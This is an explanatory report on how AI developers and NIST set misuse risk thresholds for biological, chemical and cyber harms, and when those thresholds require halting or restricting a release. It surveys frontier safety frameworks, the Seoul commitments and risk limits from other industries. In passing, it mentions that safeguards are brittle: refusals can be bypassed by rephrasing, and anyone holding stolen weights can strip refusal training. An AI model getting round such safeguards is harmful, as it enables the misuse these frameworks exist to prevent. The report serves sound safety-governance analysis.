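# Risk thresholds for AI misuse: how developers set them and what makes them halt or restrict a release

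## What a misuse threshold is and where it is written down

A misuse threshold is an AI developer's limit on how much a model may help people do deliberate harm before the developer has to add protections or hold the model back. These limits mainly cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers publish them in policies called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable current models.

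OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets such a limit for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must have strong security controls to protect a High model from theft, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model outside the company. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI had not worked out what protection would be enough for a Critical model when it wrote the framework, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has.

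### Risk, capability and tolerance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm. The definition covers both the probability and the size of the harm, and it excludes accidents. An attacker usually has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them, so controls on dangerous materials may matter more. NIST therefore recommends that developers start from a threat profile, which describes who might misuse the model, for what task, in what way, and how harm would follow. The profile behind OpenAI's High level describes a terrorist attack by non-state actors using a known type of agent.

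A developer can set two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on harm, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cybercrime by more than one percentage point (the figures are invented). A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do, such as OpenAI's High level. OpenAI also defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This is only part of a risk threshold because OpenAI gives no probability, so a reader cannot work out how large a chance of such harm the company would accept.

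Every organisation has a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept, whether or not it writes down a number. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no number. Once a model has reached one of its misuse thresholds, the company releases it only after judging that the remaining risk is at "an acceptable level". The company lists factors it may weigh, such as how well the protections work, how widely the model will be released and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It acknowledges that these assessments often involve subjective analysis. Outsiders can infer the company's risk tolerance only from the releases it approves.

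### Uplift, marginal risk and what safeguards leave behind

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Holden Karnofsky describes the ideal way to measure it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Two groups of reasonably talented people without deep expertise would try to make and release a weapon. Both would have basic equipment, textbooks and search engines, and one would also have the model. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would produce a real weapon, so testers use harmless stand-ins or test single steps.

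Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, so it depends on which tools are included in the comparison. OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model, however, Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that if a rival's model is just as capable and has few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A model can therefore be over the threshold but add little risk compared with other public models, and that comparison becomes easier to pass each time another developer releases a dangerous model.

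Safeguards are measures that keep people from misusing or stealing a model. NIST's examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs, limiting who has access, and releasing the model in stages. The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and runs on, need their own security measures. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training and avoid the filters on the developer's website.

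Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is rarely zero. NIST says current safeguards are often brittle and gives the example of models that refuse a harmful request but comply when the user rephrases it. A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin of safety between the risk it measures and the limit, since real attackers may have more time and knowledge than the testers had.

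### If a model can do X, then Y

Most capability thresholds have a conditional form: if a model can do X, then Y must be in place before release. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the clearest worked example, though it is an advocate's account, since he helped develop the idea in 2023 and has encouraged companies to adopt it. In his example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development at the first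 warning signs. Because tests only approximate the real task, a developer can also apply Y when a model seems to be getting near X, without waiting for proof.

Setting a threshold before any such model exists gives developers time to build protections. Karnofsky cites Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which said that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set of safeguards before the models that needed them. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can also agree on the rule, because those who expect them soon get protections soon, while those who expect them late or never have to do little beyond testing. The people who design the tests know what to look for if the threshold is set early. An early threshold also makes it harder for a developer with a finished product and a disappointing test result to change the threshold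 so that the product passes.

A threshold is easier to write in advance than the protections it requires. Google DeepMind says that it may decide on the specific protections only when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about either the tests or the protections. For its Critical level, OpenAI prescribes a halt in place of specific protections. That rule became a practical matter on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing.

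### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR, an organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, according to its own report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023, with safety levels loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI followed later that year, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its policy on 17 May 2024.

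Four days later, in connection with the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

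AGORA's archive copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full wording. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". They would describe processes for further developing and deploying a model only if they assessed that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds.

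That last promise covers development as well as release, which makes it broader than OpenAI's rule for High models. Each company sets its own thresholds, and how much the promise forbids depends on where it sets them. A company may define a threshold by what the model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. The company makes that assessment itself, and it may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly.

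### Who has a framework

Four more companies joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. According to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025. The table follows METR's reading of which frameworks contain capability thresholds and which state conditions for halting development or a release.

| Developer | Framework | Capability thresholds | Halting release | Halting development |
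|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No | No |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
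| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No |

Only six of the twelve say under what conditions they would halt both release and development, although the Seoul promise covered both. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published no frontier safety policy. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

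Several of these policies have changed since METR's count, and the entry for Anthropic describes one that is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it has made some commitments that apply only if its competitors do the same.

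The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing and updating fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It also says the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### What "voluntary" means now

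Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework". In 2023, no company had to have such a policy or keep to it. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to measurable tiers of risk, defined at least partly by capability, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Neither text specifies how capable a model must be before its developer has to hold it back, so developers still choose how high to set their thresholds.

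It is less clear which document the duty to comply covers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. If a company makes a promise only in its voluntary policy, the legal duty may not cover it, and the company could then drop it by publishing a new version of the policy.

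## What the two NIST drafts tell a developer to do

The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, wrote two drafts of its guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1. It released the first in July 2024 and a longer one on 15 January 2025. In the 2024 draft, NIST told developers to set a risk threshold for each way someone might misuse a model. In the 2025 draft, NIST dropped that instruction and told them to plan protections for each dangerous capability they expected the model to have.

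Both drafts cover "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to public safety, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards. Each draft has seven objectives with numbered practices under them, mainly for the company that builds the model. A developer may also use its own practices, and NIST suggests explaining why they work at least as well.

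### A limit for each threat

Practice 2.1 in NIST's 2024 draft was to "identify a level of misuse risk which the organization considers unacceptable". The developer would first list its threat profiles and assess the harm each could lead to. It would then set a risk threshold for each profile, considering how much cheaper the model made the malicious task, how many more people could carry it out, and whether they could do it on a larger scale. A company might set one limit for ransomware gangs and another for terrorists seeking a pathogen.

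Developers set these thresholds themselves. NIST told them to weigh benefits against risks and to keep refining the thresholds, for instance if the expected benefits grew. A developer could therefore raise a threshold because a new model looked especially useful and still follow the guidance. However, NIST listed the thresholds among the documents a developer could share with the public or with selected outsiders, which would let anyone who had seen the old threshold tell that it had changed.

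Later practices depended on these thresholds. Under Practice 3.2, a developer planning a more capable model would combine its estimate of what the model could do with the chance that someone would steal it. If the resulting risk exceeded the threshold, the developer would adjust or halt development until the risk was back within it. Under Objective 5, the developer would widen access only when it had adequately managed the misuse risk, which meant at minimum that the risk was within its tolerance. Otherwise it would decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release.

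### What changed in January 2025

The table compares the practices that bear most directly on thresholds and on stopping.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations, considering the organisation's risk tolerances |
| Theft (3.2) | Adjust or halt development until the risk is within the thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the risk is "adequately managed" |
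| Attempts to break the safeguards (4.2) | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence when choosing the testers |
| Release (5.3) | Decide whether to modify, delay or cancel | Decide whether to modify or delay |
| If no safeguard is enough (Appendix B) | Change the development plan or do not develop the model | Change the development plan, delaying development if necessary |
| Disclosure (7.2) | Inform independent recipients who are able to publicise failings | Share information with other organisations "as appropriate" |

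The 2025 draft keeps the idea of a risk tolerance. NIST tells developers to consider their "organizational risk tolerances" when they plan mitigations, and to record why a release was within them. It does not tell them to decide what those tolerances are or to write them down. A developer could therefore record that a release was within its tolerance without stating how much risk that was.

The new Practice 2.1 resembles the "if a model can do X, then Y" form that companies use in their own frameworks. The developer names a capability, identifies the mitigations it would require, and sets out evidence that those mitigations would be enough. But NIST does not tell the developer to specify how good a model must be at a task before the mitigations apply. OpenAI's High level, by comparison, applies when a model can meaningfully help novices create a known threat.

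One instruction to halt remains in the 2025 draft, in Practice 3.2. When a developer learns of an increased risk of unauthorised access to the model, it should "adjust or halt further development" until it has adequately managed that risk. NIST also kept the rule that a developer should build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if it can protect the model well enough. NIST generally uses "unauthorised access" to mean an intrusion into the company's systems, as distinct from misuse by someone with a legitimate account, including a user who jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its restrictions). The instruction to halt therefore covers a spy who might copy the weights, but not a customer who jailbreaks the model. The draft addresses the customer's misuse through the weaker language on modifying or delaying a release, and through Appendix B's suggestion that delaying development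 "may be appropriate" if no practical safeguard is sufficient.

#### Two meanings of a margin of safety

NIST's first draft describes the margin of safety as a gap between the estimated risk at release and the organisation's risk tolerance. The 2025 draft describes it as a gap between the risk measured before release and the risk the model will actually present in use. Both drafts give much the same reasons for having a margin. Attackers may have an advantage over the testers at the start, and they may find new ways to improve the model or get around its safeguards after release. Both drafts suggest a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks, but neither gives a way to calculate it.

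The difference matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. Suppose it estimates that the release will add $40 million a year to cybercrime losses, and its limit is $50 million (the figures are invented). In the 2024 sense, the margin is the $10 million between the estimate and the limit. In the 2025 sense, the margin is an allowance for the estimate being too low. If the developer expects attackers to do 50% more damage than its tests suggest, it adds $20 million and plans for $60 million. The new estimate is more realistic, but the developer still needs a limit to compare it with.

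### The 2025 draft as a procedure

Before training begins, NIST tells the developer to forecast the new model's capabilities from "proxy models", which are models already in use that are likely to have similar abilities. A company building a model to write and check software, for example, would look at how often people had misused comparable models, how useful those models were for real attacks, and how well their safeguards had held up. It would give most weight to models that many people had used and studied. If the forecast was uncertain, it would plan to test more often during training and prepare more mitigations than it expected to need.

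The developer then writes its threat profiles. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state would use a model's ability to find software flaws differently. The developer next estimates likelihood and impact, which it can do in numbers or in words. It considers how many people might want to do the harm, what tools they already have, and obstacles such as access to materials and how prepared society is to defend itself. NIST also suggests comparing earlier predictions with what proxy models did, which would show whether the developer's estimates tended to be too high or too low.

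The mitigation plan follows from those estimates. It covers security for the weights, research on safeguards that do not exist yet, the tests to run before release, and the process for deciding on release. The developer should also set out "concrete steps" to take if later measurements show the mitigations to be inadequate. This is the nearest the 2025 draft comes to an advance commitment, but a company could commit to anything from withholding the model to merely reviewing the matter.

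The developer tests both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. It measures capabilities with quick automated tests first, then moves to slower, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. To test the safeguards, a red team plays the attacker and tries to get past them. The red team should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If it has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by making its task easier.

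The developer uses those results to estimate the residual risk of the planned release. The same model can pose a different risk if it is opened to more people or if they can adjust it. If the developer has added safeguards because of the tests, NIST suggests having the red team test the new version. The developer can then decide whether to release the model, leaving a margin of safety. If it cannot adequately manage the risk, it considers modifying or delaying the release, for example by adding safeguards, taking more time to measure the risk or limiting access.

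Finally, the developer records the basis for its decision and publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards and internal decision-making. It monitors the released model for misuse and uses what it learns to update the threat profiles. The developer may be unable to recall a model once its weights are public, so NIST suggests first offering the model through an online service, where the developer can observe how people use it.

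### What the draft adds for chemical and biological weapons

Appendix D of the 2025 draft applies the procedure to chemical and biological agents. NIST suggests planning for three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. The scenarios range from releasing a known agent to designing a new one.

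For each scenario, the developer asks which barriers the model would remove. Some are technical, such as not knowing how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Others are operational, such as having to obtain equipment or get an order past a supplier's checks. Barriers can also be motivational, because someone may never try if the work looks too difficult. NIST expects models to help more readily with laboratory procedures than with acquiring specialised equipment. If a model removes only the technical barriers, the attacker may still be unable to do much harm.

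NIST gives the US government a role here because developers usually know little about terrorists. Agencies can supply threat profiles and information on how likely attacks are. The estimates will still be rough, since there have been few chemical or biological attacks from which to calculate a baseline.

The appendix also sorts capabilities by how much legitimate use they have, and suggests different access rules for each group.

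| Type of capability | Examples | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing scientific literature, planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory troubleshooting, synthesising or designing an agent | Proof of institutional affiliation as well, with closer monitoring |
| Predominantly harmful | Dispersing an agent, evading the screening of DNA orders | Highly restricted access, strong security and continuous monitoring |

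This table links capabilities to protections more specifically than anything else in either draft, but it goes by the type of task, regardless of how well the model performs it. A model that gives poor advice on laboratory troubleshooting belongs in the same row as one that matches an expert. A developer could use the table to decide who should have access to a capability, but would need its own threshold to decide when a model is good enough for the restriction to matter.

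The advice on testing has the same gap. NIST says that studies of uplift generally need enough participants "to rule out concerning effect sizes", but it does not say how large an effect is concerning. A developer has to decide that before it can work out how many people to recruit. When tests give conflicting results, though, NIST says the developer should err towards caution and try to avoid wrongly concluding that a dangerous capability is absent.

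### What it adds for cyberattacks

In Appendix E, NIST describes three ways a model could increase cyberattacks. Automation lets an attacker make more attempts with the same resources, attainment raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and accessibility lets more people carry out attacks. Cyberattacks are easier to scale than biological attacks because an automated attack does not need a person to act in the physical world.

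NIST works through one calculation. Imagine that a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. An attack now takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts in the same period. If harm rises in proportion, the total becomes 1.25 times the baseline, and the risk from the model is the difference:

1.25 × baseline − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

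The baseline is the harm that this type of attack already causes, including direct losses and indirect ones such as lost business and the cost of defences. NIST warns that harm is unlikely to grow simply in proportion to the number of attempts. The extra targets might be harder to break into, so harm would grow more slowly. Cheaper attacks might also attract new attackers, which would make it grow faster. For rare but very damaging events, NIST suggests that the developer instead multiply the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes.

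The calculation ends with an estimate of added harm. If these attacks already cost $8 billion a year (again an invented figure), the model would add $2 billion. NIST does not say whether a company should release such a model, or how to weigh the $2 billion against the model's value to people who defend computer systems.

Protections are also harder to design for cyberattacks, because harmful and legitimate requests can look the same. A criminal can ask for help finding flaws in a program while claiming to be its developer. NIST therefore suggests monitoring accounts over longer periods, and giving verified defenders early access to a highly capable model so that they can fix some of the flaws before others can use it. It adds that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that many old systems can no longer receive them. A head start of a few weeks would do little to protect those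 old systems.

### What the developer still decides alone

Neither draft gives a figure for acceptable risk, names a capability that a company must never release, or sets a minimum level of protection. In the 2025 draft, NIST presents its practices as examples that organisations can follow "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. Two companies with identical test results could therefore make opposite decisions about release while both following the guidance.

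That was also possible under the 2024 draft, since each company set its own thresholds, but others could have checked each company's decision against its stated limit. A developer that fully followed the 2025 draft would instead leave a detailed record of its threat profiles, tests, safeguards and reasoning. An expert could find mistakes in that record, such as a red team that had too little time. It would be harder to object that the company had accepted too much risk if it had never stated how much it would accept.

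Neither draft requires an outsider to approve a release. The 2024 version came closer to outside oversight, because NIST wanted the people who received information about a company's practices to be independent and able to disclose its failings publicly. In the 2025 version, NIST says outside evaluators and auditors can help hold developers accountable, but it gives them no say in the release decision. A developer may also limit what it shares if the details are sensitive. This is reasonable for biological weapons, because a detailed threat profile could help an attacker, but it means the public may learn the least about the most serious risks.

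### What commenters wanted, and what NIST explained

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the 2024 draft, including researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit based in Oxford. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), by the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, requested five changes to the second draft. The first was a recommendation to companies on risk thresholds. The group otherwise praised the new draft for its fuller guidance to other companies in the supply chain and more detail on timelines.

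Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, called the 2024 draft "an important first step". They especially welcomed its account of measurement difficulties, including the unclear relationship between a measured capability and real harm, and the lack of mature ways to test safeguards. They cited these difficulties as the reason for the association's recommended changes.

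Poor measurement is a serious problem when applying a threshold, because a developer may not be able to tell which side of it a model is on. It is a weaker reason for not having a threshold. A company can decide how much harm it is willing to risk even if it can only estimate the harm roughly, and the margin of safety is there to allow for that uncertainty. Poor measurement is also a reason to avoid precise figures that suggest more accuracy than the estimates have.

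Other commenters focused on how the guidance worked. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended separating predictable risks from those that depend on how people use a system, and asked for a way to report misuse after release. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, responding to the 2024 draft, proposed ordering the objectives by stage of a model's life, from the first assessment to the analysis of incidents. The 2025 draft extended the practice on internal reporting to cover concerns from the public and added a diagram placing the objectives along the lifecycle, but kept their order. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

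NIST has not publicly explained why it removed the threshold for each threat profile. Its announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists five main changes: more detail on testing, the appendices on particular threats, greater emphasis on marginal risk, guidance suited to developers of open models, and material for other companies in the supply chain. Some of these changes may be connected with the removal, but the announcement does not mention thresholds.

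### Still a draft in late 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, lists the status from that date as "processing consultation". ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, reported that NIST planned to use "Draft NIST AI 800-1" as one source for new guidance on securing AI systems. NIST has also published higher-numbered documents in the same series, including AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations.

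The body that wrote the drafts has changed its name twice. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and would act as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Morales, 2026). NIST now calls the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it is still industry's main contact.

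CAISSI is still working on how to measure misuse risk. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces another draft, on how to evaluate the uplift that AI systems give people. "SI" is the new official term for AI. CAISSI requested public comment on the draft on 24 November 2026.

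## Choosing the kind of threshold and how high to set it

A developer can use a risk threshold, a capability threshold or both. People care about harm, but nobody can measure in advance how much of it a model will cause. Capability is easier to test, but a capable model may do little harm if few people want to misuse it or if other obstacles stop them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would take a model past that level, and base its release decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

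The amount of computation used to train a model is even easier to check. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such a figure only to pick out models for closer inspection, because it is a very rough guide to what a model can do.

### The case against deciding by risk alone

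Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) see unreliable risk estimates as the main problem with risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimators depend on models and expert judgement. The risk of rare but very damaging events is hard to estimate in any field. Companies also lack the intelligence on attackers that governments hold.

In its comments on NIST's 2024 draft, GovAI therefore objected to the guidance that developers should compare a risk estimate with a risk threshold before releasing a model. It wanted NIST to recommend capability thresholds as well, with risk thresholds used mainly to set them. NIST's 2025 draft dropped the risk thresholds without adding capability thresholds.

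A strict risk limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If, for example, the limit were a 1% chance of some disaster and an honest estimate came out at 1.2%, changing one uncertain assumption could be enough to clear the release. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each assessor only one step of an attack to estimate, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. Regulators could also check the company's figures or make their own estimates.

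A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold by building a risk model, which traces how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm. The company then looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether power plants need new requirements.

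Even here, Koessler and colleagues do not think the risk estimate should be decisive. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too high, either because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. If the estimate exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is a sensible way to treat a poor measurement, but it weakens the limit considerably, because almost any estimate of misuse risk is uncertain enough to give a company a good reason to distrust it.

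### What a capability threshold hides

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, argue that companies measure the wrong thing when they test capabilities, which are only the source of risk. A capability test can miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm comes about. Two companies could use the same capability threshold and accept very different risks, for instance if one had ten times as many users and checked their identities less carefully.

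Koessler and colleagues partly agree. They observe that companies seem to ask whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely that is. The resulting threshold may be too strict if attackers cannot get the model or society is well defended. A company may also be much stricter about one danger than another without knowing it. It could compare its biological and cyber thresholds by putting both into the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage a year.

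*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the industry's cyber thresholds for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It criticises yes-or-no limits, which treat a model as risky just above the line and safe just below it. It also finds undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and only a few numbers. Three of these measure cost, time or productivity rather than the probability of harm. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, used a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

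Readers usually cannot work out the missing probability either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores G42's policy at 2% on risk modelling because the policy does not define a method. GovAI told NIST that most developers seemed to set capability thresholds by "a somewhat unstructured process".

A company that sets a capability threshold still has to estimate risk. If it requires safeguards once a model helps novices cause harm, but not before, it has judged that the risk below that point is acceptable. That judgement is as uncertain as a numerical estimate would be, and harder to dispute because nobody has written it down. The better argument for capability thresholds is that the company makes the difficult judgement once, in advance, and afterwards only needs to test the model. It could still publish the risk estimate behind the threshold, even if that estimate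 did not decide any release, so that outsiders could say which assumption they thought was wrong.

### How other industries decide what is acceptable

The US Federal Aviation Administration says failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. Murray and colleagues translate this into one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator considers the risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

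Koessler and colleagues found three main ways in which regulators set numerical risk thresholds. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few, notably in shipping, systematically weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied the limits of another industry or country. In its comments to NIST, GovAI lists surveying the public as another option.

Copying existing limits works better for some risks than others. Many regulators allow a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death to an individual, but they disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI company setting a limit for mass-casualty attacks could therefore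 cite precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵ ÷ N². This works out as follows:

| Deaths in one accident | N | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion |

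Under one principle for setting thresholds, an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. A company that adopted it would have to be far stricter about a pathogen that could kill thousands than about many small attacks that together have the same expected number of deaths.

In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists several ways AI differs from these industries. Nuclear engineers can often calculate risk from how frequently components have failed, while AI developers rely mostly on expert opinion. Aviation rules mainly address accidents, but misuse involves people who look for ways around each protection. People can also use a general-purpose model for almost anything, unlike a nuclear plant, which has one clear purpose.

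These differences make it hard to transfer the numbers, because a limit of one in a billion is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. The two-limit system would transfer more easily. A company could name a level of risk it would never accept and, below that level, keep adding safeguards as long as their cost was reasonable. GovAI's comments also define "red lines" as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

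Aviation and nuclear operators do not set their own risk limits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set them for AI too, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The Forum says deciding how much risk is worth accepting requires public debate.

### Weighing the benefits

A more useful technology can justify a higher limit, but setting that limit requires a way to compare benefits with deaths. Maritime regulators based their comparison on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used airlines' revenue as a measure of aviation's benefit to society, calculated the revenue per death, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

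Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out many of the benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries. Having the company do the calculation itself is also a problem, because it would be weighing its own revenue against harm to victims of an attack who may never have used its product.

Koessler and colleagues say that regulators or companies should count AI's benefits when they define a threshold. The usual advice in other industries is to ignore benefits when deciding whether an activity has exceeded the limit for unacceptable risk. A company that counted the benefits at both stages could set a generous limit because AI is useful, and then exceed it because a new model is especially useful.

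The people setting a limit must also decide whether they would rather risk holding back a harmless model, by setting it low, or releasing a dangerous one, by setting it high. Like NIST, Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety for more severe harm, and they also favour one for irreversible harm. This supports a stricter limit for engineered pathogens than for fraud, where a bank can sometimes return the money.

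### Choosing a baseline

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would generally limit how much AI increases the risk. They would state this limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The company must then decide what to measure the increase from.

A company could compare each model with what was available on a fixed date. The Frontier Model Forum says this gives a clear and consistent standard, but companies may find it hard to keep if their competitors are less careful. It also ignores changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. Alternatively, the company could compare each model with what is available when it is released. The Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. In an invented example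 where the limit is 0.01 additional successful attacks a year, twenty successive models could each add that amount and pass, but together they would add 0.2 attacks a year.

When the Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, developers were using different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared a new model with the tools then available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model made possible an outcome that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models.

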